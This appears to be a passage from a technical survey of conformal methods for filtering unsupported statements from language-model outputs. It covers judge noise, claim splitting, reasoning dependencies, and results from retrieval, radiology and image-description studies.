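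In two studies, systems abstained more often and their error rates fell as more labels were flipped. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of questions that the system answered from 85% to 8.5%. In *SCOPE* (2026), where a judge picks the better of two answers or abstains, flipping 20% often left almost no verdicts.

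These results are less reassuring because a judge's mistakes are not random. In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) tested the batch selection rule described earlier for whole answers, using 1,000 calibration examples whose recorded quality contained simulated errors. When the errors overstated quality on average, as a lenient judge would, the FDR rose well above its limit. When they understated quality, the rule missed many good candidates. Even errors that averaged zero reduced the number of good candidates it found by more than 20%.

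### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With a small set of human labels, a developer can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust the limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use two rates: the catch rate c, which is the share of unsupported items that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate f, which is the share of supported items that it flags by mistake. If the true unsupported share is α, the judge will on average flag a share

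α′ = f + (c − f) × α.

The developer therefore tests whether the judge's rate is below α′, with a margin for the uncertainty in c, f and that rate.

For GPT-5.1 in the table above, c is 68% and f is 12%, so a 10% limit on unsupported statements becomes a 17.8% limit on flagged statements. With those 200 human labels, 10,000 labels from the judge and 95% confidence, the margin is 4 percentage points, and the judge may flag at most 13.8%. It would flag 12.2% even if every statement were supported, so passing would require a true unsupported share below about 2.8%. An exact binomial test on the 200 human labels alone would pass with up to 12 unsupported statements, or 6%, so the developer would do better to ignore this judge. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge helps only if its two rates are good enough.

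Their method assumes that the judge has the same two rates on the human-labelled sample as on the rest of the data. Filtering makes this assumption harder to satisfy because the unsupported statements that pass the filter tend to be the most convincing, and a judge will probably catch fewer of them. The human labels should therefore come from statements that the filter would keep.

Another correction does not model the judge's errors at all. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the error rate at each threshold as

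(average error on many responses, according to the judge) + (average of true error minus judged error, on the human-labelled responses).

If the judge finds an error rate of 5% on 10,000 responses, and humans find a rate 3.8 points higher than the judge does on another 300, the estimate is 8.8%. This estimate is right on average however accurate the judge is, because adding the difference corrects for the judge's bias. An accurate judge also makes it more precise than the human labels alone. To limit the FDR, the developer adds a safety margin and tests thresholds in a fixed order. The guarantee requires independent responses from one source and a judge fixed in advance. Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on classification tasks, not text filters, but it looks like the safer choice for a filter because it does not assume constant error rates.

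Corrections that use only noisy labels need stronger assumptions. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, but the user must know the noise level. The method also assumes that items with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabeled. This assumption fails if judges mislabel fluent falsehoods more often than clumsy ones. Yu and colleagues propose a correction for more general noise, but their proof that it controls the FDR holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

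Human checks must include statements that the judge approved, since a developer who checks only the flagged ones will miss any that were wrongly approved. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a valid audit selects items at random with known probabilities and gives every item some chance of selection. Adding more judges cannot replace this audit unless the developer makes assumptions about how the judges' errors are related. Badshah and colleagues let the judge withhold uncertain verdicts, but this does not help if the developer then drops those statements, because the calibration set becomes easier than the text that the filter handles later.

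Human labels also contain mistakes. When Rahali and colleagues reviewed 37 disagreements between GPT-5.1 and the annotators, they changed 7 of the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for such mistakes if the human error rates are known and humans and the judge err independently on items with the same true label.

### Supported is not the same as true

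Even perfect labels show only whether the reference supports a statement. Suppose the Harbour Museum's page gives its opening year as 1994, but the museum opened in 1996. A filter that checks answers against the page will keep the wrong year and delete the right one, and neither decision counts as an error.

Sources often leave more claims unsettled than they contradict. In the biographies that Rahali and colleagues filtered, Wikipedia supported 41% of the claims, refuted 5% and did not settle the other 54%. More than nine tenths of the "unsupported" claims were therefore unsettled rather than refuted, and some of those were probably true. The researchers also had people check 198 claims that survived filtering. The checkers found 164 supported, 11 refuted and 23 unsettled, so 94% were correct if the unsettled ones are left out and 83% if they count as errors.

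Under an FDR limit, the share of false statements can therefore fall anywhere within a range. If 5% of kept statements are unsupported, and 2% of the supported ones are false because the source is wrong, then between 1.9% and 6.9% of kept statements are false, depending on how many of the unsupported ones are true.

Labelling rules also differ on statements that are neither supported nor false. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels statements as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts everything except "supported" as an error. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective statements.

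Many factuality measures ignore relevance, so a model can improve its score by adding supported facts that nobody asked for. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for improving factuality. One method rewards supported claims even if they are irrelevant, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained irrelevant claims. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the measured share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source or the judge affected the results more than any training method did.

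### What counts as one statement

The error rates also depend on how the software splits the text. Suppose a response has four sentences containing ten facts, and the source supports all but one fact, which shares a sentence with two supported ones. Before filtering, 25% of the sentences are unsupported but only 10% of the facts. If the filter deletes that whole sentence, it also removes two supported facts, but the FNR for sentences is zero because the sentence counts as unsupported.

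Splitting text into single facts worked better than splitting it into sentences in a small test by Rahali and colleagues, with 120 calibration prompts and 60 test prompts. With single facts, 65% of the kept claims were supported, compared with 30% with sentences. The sentence version kept most of its claims. The size of the difference is uncertain because the data were randomly divided only once.

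Duplicate statements change the rates without changing what the reader learns. If a filter keeps eight supported statements and two unsupported ones, 20% of its output is unsupported. If the splitter extracts each supported statement twice, the share falls to 2 in 18, or 11%. Whole-response error is less sensitive to duplicates, because repeating a supported statement does not remove an unsupported one.

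The splitter also determines which parts of the text count. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything as verifiable can unfairly penalise a model for examples and hypothetical cases. Leaving them out makes the denominator smaller. The splitter can also miss a factual claim, and no later step will check it. The missed claim disappears if the system builds the final answer from the kept statements, but it stays in if the system deletes rejected statements from the original text.

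Very small pieces can lose the context that gives them meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that forcing every claim into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into vague fragments. Splitting each claim into only as many facts as it contains avoided the largest losses in accuracy. The paper also tries a second check of each fact with the full claim as context.

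Some splitters rewrite each piece to restore context, but the rewriting can add errors. *TriQua* (2026) compares several splitters on whether each piece makes sense alone and whether the original text entails it. VeriScore, a tool that extracts verifiable claims, did best on the first measure but less well on the second, because it sometimes added information not in the text. A filter may then delete a correct sentence because the splitter made a mistake.

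Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that there is no agreed way to split text. A 5% limit on the FDR therefore has a definite meaning only when the splitter is specified.

### Putting the statements back together

Mohri and Hashimoto's method assumes that when a language model merges the kept statements back into prose, it neither adds nor removes a claim. Formally, the reference must entail the merged text exactly when it entails every kept statement.

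A rewrite can break this assumption with a single word. "Ana Ruiz became director in 2004" and "Sunday entry became free in 2004" may both be supported, but "Ruiz became director in 2004 and therefore made Sunday entry free" adds a causal claim that is in neither statement. A model may also attach a pronoun to the wrong person, drop "about" before a number, or fill a gap with information from its training data. If the model leaves out a supported statement, the output stays correct but the true FNR rises.

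Deleting claims can mislead readers even when the remaining claims are merged faithfully. GPT-4's original answer about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a note that more information was needed. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Everything left was correct, but a reader who wanted the football player would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

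Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the kept statements next to the merged text so that users can compare them. A developer could also skip the rewrite and show the statements as a list. A second check on the merged text may catch new errors, but the original guarantee does not cover any repairs that follow. Rahali and colleagues note that a system that repairs claims or generates new ones must be calibrated as a whole. In practice, that means labelling the complete system's final texts.

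### Statements that depend on earlier ones

Filtering statements one by one works poorly for proofs and calculations. In one of GPT-4's solutions, the second step derived an expression for the slope of a line, and the third step set "these" two expressions equal. An ordinary filter deleted the second step but kept the third. Each remaining step was correct, but the third no longer made sense without the second.

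Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, use a stricter standard. A sequence of steps is coherently factual if each one can be deduced from the earlier steps, the problem and the accepted background knowledge. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the earlier steps that each step uses. This gives a dependency graph.
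2. At each threshold, the filter removes the steps that score too low, then removes every step that relies on a removed one, directly or indirectly.
3. For each calibration solution, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which the output is coherently factual there and at every higher threshold.
4. The split conformal quantile of these values becomes the filter's threshold.

With a threshold of 0.70, a four-step solution might give these results:

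| Step | Steps it uses | Score | Kept by an ordinary filter | Kept with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| B | none | 0.60 | no | no |
| C | A and B | 0.95 | yes | no |
| D | C | 0.80 | yes | no |

Removing the doubtful step B also removed two good steps, C and D. A second version reduces such losses by averaging each step's score with the median score of the steps that depend on it. The median for C and D is 0.875, which raises B's score to 0.74, so all four steps pass at the current threshold. The threshold would change too, because the developer has to calibrate with the new scores.

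The filtered output is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the graph is wrong, provided that annotators judge the filtered outputs directly. Annotators can do less work by judging each step once, assuming that the steps it depends on are correct, but these labels rely on the graph. On the MATH problems, calibration with these labels still met its targets when annotators judged the filtered outputs directly.

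Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused GPT-4's solutions from the original conformal factuality experiment, which covered only 50 problems. At 90% coherent factuality, their filter kept close to 80% of the steps, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. The ordinary filter missed its targets under this stricter standard. Applying the graph only after ordinary filtering made the output coherent but removed more than the target required.

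The filter did not recover more final answers. At a 10% error limit, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. But the outputs were a better starting point for a second attempt. When GPT models received the filtered solution and filled in the gaps, their error rate changed as follows:

| Error limit used for filtering | Error rate before filtering | After completing coherent output | After completing ordinary filtered output |
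|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 28% | 14% | 19% |

The guarantee does not cover these completed solutions, because the model has added new steps. The method also needs text with a real order of reasoning. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles. GPT-4o also had trouble building graphs for long solutions.

In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) extend the idea to physics by checking each step as the model writes it. When a check fails, the model tries another continuation from the steps already verified. They report that 91.7% of the reasoning was scientifically valid, against a 90% target. On PhyX, a set of physics problems, 50.1% of the answers were correct, so a high rate of valid reasoning does not guarantee a similarly high rate of correct answers.

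### Calibrating the sampling instead of cutting the text

Emmenegger and colleagues propose a system that either returns one of 20 sampled answers whole, without deleting statements, or declines to answer. The answers it returns approximately follow the distribution that the model would produce if it could write only high-scoring answers. The researchers call this distribution a posterior.

The option to decline has a weight of 10%, and the 20 answers share the other 90%. If k of the 20 answers pass the threshold and w of those contain an error, the chance of returning an answer with an error is

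(0.9 × w/20) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × k/20).

When eight answers pass and two of them are wrong, this value is 20%. It rises to 32% if a stricter threshold leaves four answers, including the same two wrong ones. Calibration therefore uses the highest value at any stricter threshold, which had little downside in the experiments.

The guarantee holds for any number of calibration prompts if the system also samples 20 answers for each new prompt. If the system draws from the posterior in some other way, Emmenegger and colleagues prove the guarantee only in the limit as the number of sampled answers grows.

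The method returns the chosen answer unchanged, so it does not need the merging assumption and it keeps the steps of a proof together. But it cannot return partial answers. The ordinary filter spreads its deletions fairly evenly over prompts, while this system returns full-length answers to easy prompts and mostly declines the hard ones. Someone who asks about an obscure person may get no biography, where a filter would have kept a few reliable facts. The system also cannot return a correct answer that the model is very unlikely to write.

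It also needs far more computing and labelling. Each new prompt requires generating 20 answers and scoring every claim in them. Calibrating on 632 biography prompts requires labels for 12,640 answers. Having people label them would be very expensive, so Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-5.4. Their guarantee therefore limits how often the system returns an answer that GPT-5.4 would label as wrong.

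## What tests of complete filters found

A filter that deletes everything never leaves an error, so a test of a complete filter also has to measure what remains. The broadest such test is *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, published in March 2026. It covers three tasks:

| Task | Size | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Short biographies (FActScore) | 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
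| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 1,050 problems in most tests | Background knowledge that gpt-5-nano wrote for each problem |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 queries in most tests | The dataset's long answer |

The researchers assume a perfect search, so the reference text always contains or implies the answer. Any failure must then come from the model that wrote the answer or from the filter. Real searches often return the wrong pages, so these tests are easier than ordinary use.

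The experiments used thirteen open models from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, split the answers into statements, labelled them and merged the ones the filter kept. In many experiments it also wrote the answers. Two graduate students checked its labels on 200 statements. gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. So gpt-5-nano is about as reliable as either student, but a different judge would change about a quarter of the labels.

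### Measuring usefulness

All the filters in this study limit whole-response error. The usual measure of success is the share of answers with no unsupported statement, which counts an empty answer as a success. The study also uses these measures:

- the average share of true statements that the filter keeps, which is one minus the FNR
- the share of false statements that survive
- the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers with at least one statement left
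- the share of non-empty answers that contain no unsupported statement
- sufficient correctness, which is the share of filtered answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question
- conditional sufficient correctness, which is meant to cover only questions whose unfiltered answer was already sufficient.

Even a non-empty answer with no errors can be useless. If someone asks when the Harbour Museum opened and the filter keeps only "Entry costs €8", the remaining statement is supported but doesn't answer the question.

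Conditional sufficient correctness separates information the filter removed from information the original answer lacked. The study calculates it by dividing the number of sufficient answers after filtering by the number before. The study reports that this measure always equals or exceeds plain sufficient correctness, which follows from how the two are defined. For the Qwen3 models, the difference between the two measures was larger for mathematics and Natural Questions than for biographies, which means that more of the original answers to those questions were insufficient.

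### Small scorers and large ones

The study compares small NLI models with language models prompted to rate each statement. One NLI scorer, based on DeBERTa, takes the whole reference text as its premise. Two others use RoBERTa to compare the statement with each sentence of the reference. One averages the scores from all sentences that support or contradict the statement, and the other rejects the statement if any sentence contradicts it.

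For the prompted models, asking for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not help consistently. Giving the scorer the reference text increased the share of true statements kept and left fewer answers empty.

Larger models were not reliably better scorers. Performance improved with size for Llama 3 but not for SmolLM2, and the smallest Qwen3 model sometimes beat larger ones. At a 95% target, filtering with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 left as many sufficient answers as filtering with the 32-billion-parameter version on all three tasks.

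On biographies, the DeBERTa scorer matched or beat the prompted models. On mathematics, the prompted models kept more true statements and left fewer answers empty. This may be because checking a calculation takes more than comparing it with background text. The table gives the study's estimates of computing cost for 2,000 tokens, with the ratios added:

| Model | Trillion operations | Relative to DeBERTa |
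|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.49 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 1.6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 150 | 306 |

The study describes gpt-oss-20b as needing more than 100 times as much computation as DeBERTa, but these figures give a ratio of 29 for a single rating. Averaging five ratings would raise the ratio to between about 90 and 150, depending on whether the model has to process the prompt again each time. Even at 29 times the computation, a prompted model is hard to justify for biographies. Every scorer still had the main problem of keeping few true statements at strict targets.

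### Another model's answers and planted errors

To test how filters perform when the answers come from a different model, the researchers calibrated them on 50 of the GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment and applied them to answers from smaller models. For comparison, they also calibrated filters on 50 answers from the smaller model being filtered. With GPT-4 calibration, the share of error-free outputs fell furthest below target for mathematics and at strict targets. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, because with 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, the true success rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

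Some NLI scorers still met their targets on Qwen3-4B's answers, but only by removing many more true statements. The same scorers missed their targets when Llama 3.2 3B replaced Qwen3-4B, so a scorer that meets its target after one change of model may miss it after another.

In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true statements in new answers with false ones. They used gpt-5-nano to turn each of these true statements into a plausible error, and had it try again if it answered no when asked whether it might have made that error itself. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as planted errors increased, and for mathematics it did so even at 10%.

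Whole-response error rises quickly in this test because an answer counts as an error if one false statement survives the filter. The test is also deliberately harsh because its false statements were selected for plausibility, unlike ordinary errors.

Planting errors in the calibration answers too brought the success rate back to the target, provided the errors were at least as common there as in the new answers. However, the stricter threshold left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how common such errors will be, because the success rate stayed well below the target when the calibration set had too few of them.

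### Scoring statements by similarity

Retrieval systems already measure how similar documents are to a question, and a filter can reuse these measurements. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the statement, and uses the highest product as the statement's score. For example, a document with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.6 to the statement has a product of 0.48.

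This score measures relevance more than support. "The museum opened in 1994" and "The museum opened in 2004" would probably have similar scores whatever the document contained. In a medical example, someone asks how soon they can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The filter removed a correct statement that no exact waiting time is specified (0.231) and kept one about the UK health service's advice (0.472). Feng and colleagues consider the removed statement irrelevant, but it seems directly relevant to the question.

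GPT-4o wrote, split and labelled the answers. On biographies, with a target of 85% error-free answers, the filter removed only 8.9% of statements, while a filter that relied on the language model's own knowledge and confidence removed 86.8%. Both met the target, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score, because retrieval also left fewer false statements to remove.

They also calibrated a separate threshold for each of five groups of medical questions, and the success rate was close to its target in every group. They chose this approach over the regression method of Cherian and colleagues because that method has to fit a new model for every response. The guarantee limits whole-response error within each group but doesn't cover the share of statements removed, which they only measured.

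### Retrieval in several steps

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) uses the same score in a system that searches up to three times and bases each new query on what it has already found. The researchers tested the system with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. They randomly split each set into one half for calibration and one for testing, and repeated the split 100 times.

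Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, filtering raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, counting empty answers as successes. But only 10% to 51% of answers had any content left, and the filter kept 4% to 31% of statements.

The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, where only 9.7% of answers were non-empty, and 72% of those were fully supported. The supported share of kept statements fell from 87.1% to 82.1% when the target rose from 80% to 95%. The unsupported share of kept statements can therefore rise with the threshold in a real filter, although this example is uncertain because each test set had only about three non-empty answers.

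### When an agent chooses the searches

Rehman and Yeh followed their previous study with a test of agentic retrieval, in which a language model decides after each search whether to search again or stop. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) allows the model up to three searches, each returning at most ten passages. The filter runs only after the model has stopped searching and written an answer.

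Letting an agent choose the searches changes the scores. Suppose someone asks where the director of the Harbour Museum was born. The first search finds the name Ana Ruiz, so the agent searches for "Ana Ruiz birthplace". The system then scores the new passage by its similarity to the second query instead of the original question. Scoring this way helps when the passage has the answer but does not mention the museum, but it could also give high scores to irrelevant statements if the agent searched for the wrong thing.

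The different search paths do not by themselves break the guarantee, as long as the same agent handles both the calibration questions and the new ones.

The study used GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, again with 60 questions from each dataset, split into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With a 95% target, the results were:

| Model and dataset | Fully supported before filtering | Answers with content left | Statements kept | Fully supported, among answers with content left |
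|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 60% | 39% | 95% |

The target holds on average. These figures imply an overall success rate of roughly 97%, but that includes empty answers. Among non-empty answers, the rate was below 95% for four of the six combinations. The filter also discarded many answers that needed no correction. GPT-6 Luna gave fully supported answers to 85% of the TriviaQA questions, but after filtering, only about 49% had a non-empty, fully supported answer.

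The small calibration set causes part of this loss. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported statement in the set. The expected success rate is then at least 30/31, or 96.8%, which is higher than the developer asked for. At a 92.5% target, the threshold is the second-highest of the 30 calibration scores. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, this change raised the share of non-empty answers from 36% to 67%.

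The results do not show whether agentic retrieval makes filtering easier, because Rehman and Yeh did not run a matched comparison. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, more of Llama 3.1 8B's answers kept some content than in the multi-hop study (39% compared with 22%, and 60% compared with 51%), but on Natural Questions fewer did (21% compared with 32%). Each model labelled its own statements, so the two models' success rates are not directly comparable and neither is a reliable measure of accuracy.

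### Flagging sentences in radiology reports

Filters for chest X-ray reports can be tested against a physician's report. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) scores a sentence by how often it recurs when a vision-language model describes the same image again. The model writes one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first report, and RadFlag flags sentences with too little support. The cut-off was six reports for the model MedVersa and four for RaDialog.

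Partial agreement counts as support. For example, the original report correctly gave the distance between a breathing tube and a landmark in the airway as 2.5 inches, while a resampled report gave it as 3.5 inches. Accepting such differences helps keep the filter from removing correct sentences because of noise in high-temperature reports. It probably also lets some wrong measurements through, because a sentence with the wrong number can still receive partial support.

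The researchers calibrated on 300 reports and tested on 208. GPT-4 labeled each sentence by comparing it with the radiologist's report, and here only full agreement counted. Its labels matched clinicians' on 84% of 547 sentences, but it accepted 47 of the 226 that the clinicians considered unsupported. GPT-4 also produced the scores, so Zhang and colleagues warn that mistakes common to the labels and scores may make the results look better than they are.

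| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences flagged | 147 of 522 (28%) | 153 of 644 (24%) |
| Supported sentences flagged | 54 of 906 (6.0%) | 61 of 711 (8.6%) |
| Flagged sentences that were unsupported | 73% | 71% |
| Unflagged sentences that were unsupported | 31% | 43% |

In the paper's formula, the 5% limit applies to the share of all sentences that are both supported and flagged. This share was 3.8% (54 of 1,428) for MedVersa and 4.5% for RaDialog. An FNR limit would divide by the supported sentences alone. The paper informally describes its limit as applying to the share of factual sentences that the system flags, which was above 5% for both models. The method also calibrates on individual sentences, so the guarantee assumes that sentences from the same report are exchangeable with new ones.

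Nothing limits the number of errors the system misses. Deleting every flagged sentence would reduce the unsupported share of MedVersa's text only from 37% to 31%. The system caught 38% of MedVersa's unsupported sentences about medical devices but only 13% of those about the lining of the lungs.

The flags were more useful for finding bad reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 unsupported sentences, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. A hospital could use the number of flags to decide which reports a radiologist should check first, though the calibration does not guarantee an error rate for the rest.

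### Describing photographs

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal factuality to image descriptions. Its method, ConfLVLM, is the CLIP-based filter that Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared with their own. Li, Yan and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 COCO photographs, split at random 50 times into 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o labelled the statements, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,182.

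Filtering reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with at least one error from 87.8% to 10.2%. The method guarantees a limit of 10% on this rate, and the small excess is within normal variation. The paper's abstract gives the final figure as 10.0% and describes both figures as error rates for claims, but the detailed results show that they are rates for whole descriptions.

The abstract also reports that the filter caught a measured 95.3% of the false statements, but this is much less impressive once the deleted true statements are counted. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.504, which combines the share of false statements caught with the share of removed statements that were false. These numbers imply that only about 34% of the removed statements were false, and the paper's results for random deletion imply that about 33% of all statements were. The filter must therefore have removed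 roughly nine statements in ten, and deleting the same number at random would have caught about 92% of the false ones.

With a more accurate model, the filter deleted even more true statements for each false one. For GPT-4o-mini, the filter reduced the share of descriptions with an error from 49.3% to 9.7%, but it deleted about 19 true statements for every false one.

Li and colleagues also let users tolerate some errors. Each description gets 3 penalty points for every object it mentions that is not in the photograph and 1 point for each error of any other type. The filter limits how often the total exceeds a chosen value. Like a count of false statements, the total never rises as the filter removes more statements.

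They used the same approach for chest X-ray reports, with 500 images from different patients and BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, as the scorer. The success rates were close to their targets. For the model MAIRA-2, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 points cut the share of empty reports by more than half. But a statement that directly contradicts the radiologist's report counts for exactly 3 points, so this setting allows a report with one such statement, which few hospitals would consider safe.

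### Results side by side

*CiteGuard*, a 2026 method for answers based on retrieved documents, achieved the best combination of accuracy and retained content. It turns each statement's score into a p-value and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, or a more cautious version of it, to decide which statements to keep. On Natural Questions and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it reduced the FDR from 28–31% to below 10% and kept 86–92% of supported statements.

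The method guarantees the FDR limit under exchangeability, but it does not guarantee the share of supported statements kept, which is only measured. About 30% of the statements were unsupported, so the filter must have rejected more than three quarters of those to get these results. That is a larger share than the decision models rejected on Hobbs and Hinson's sample at a similar loss of supported claims, perhaps because many FEVER claims are short and easy to check.

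The table compares the main results. An answer with no unsupported statements is "error-free", even if it is empty. The figures for content kept have different denominators, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Unit | Scorer | Guaranteed quantity | Target | Achieved | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* | Answer | NLI model or prompted language model | Share of error-free answers | 75–95% | Below target after a change of model or with planted errors | Few true statements at strict targets |
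| Feng and colleagues | Answer | Embedding similarity | Share of error-free answers | 85% | At least 85% | 91% of statements (biographies) |
| *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Answer | Embedding similarity | Share of error-free answers | 95% | 95.8–97.2% | 4–31% of statements |
| Rehman and Yeh | Answer | Embedding similarity | Share of error-free answers | 95% | About 97% | 11–43% of statements |
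| Zhang and colleagues | Sentence | Agreement with ten resampled reports | Share of all sentences that are supported but flagged | At most 5% | 3.8% and 4.5% | 86% and 84% of sentences, if flagged ones are deleted |
| Li and colleagues | Image description | CLIP similarity | Share of error-free descriptions | 90% | 89.8% (LLaVA-1.5) | About 10% of statements |
| Atabuzzaman and colleagues | Image description | The model's own yes-or-no probability | FDR | At most 17% | 3.6–6.5% (COCO) | 75–100% of descriptions non-empty |
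| *CiteGuard* | Statement | Match between claim and evidence | FDR | At most 10% | Below 10% | 86–92% of supported statements |
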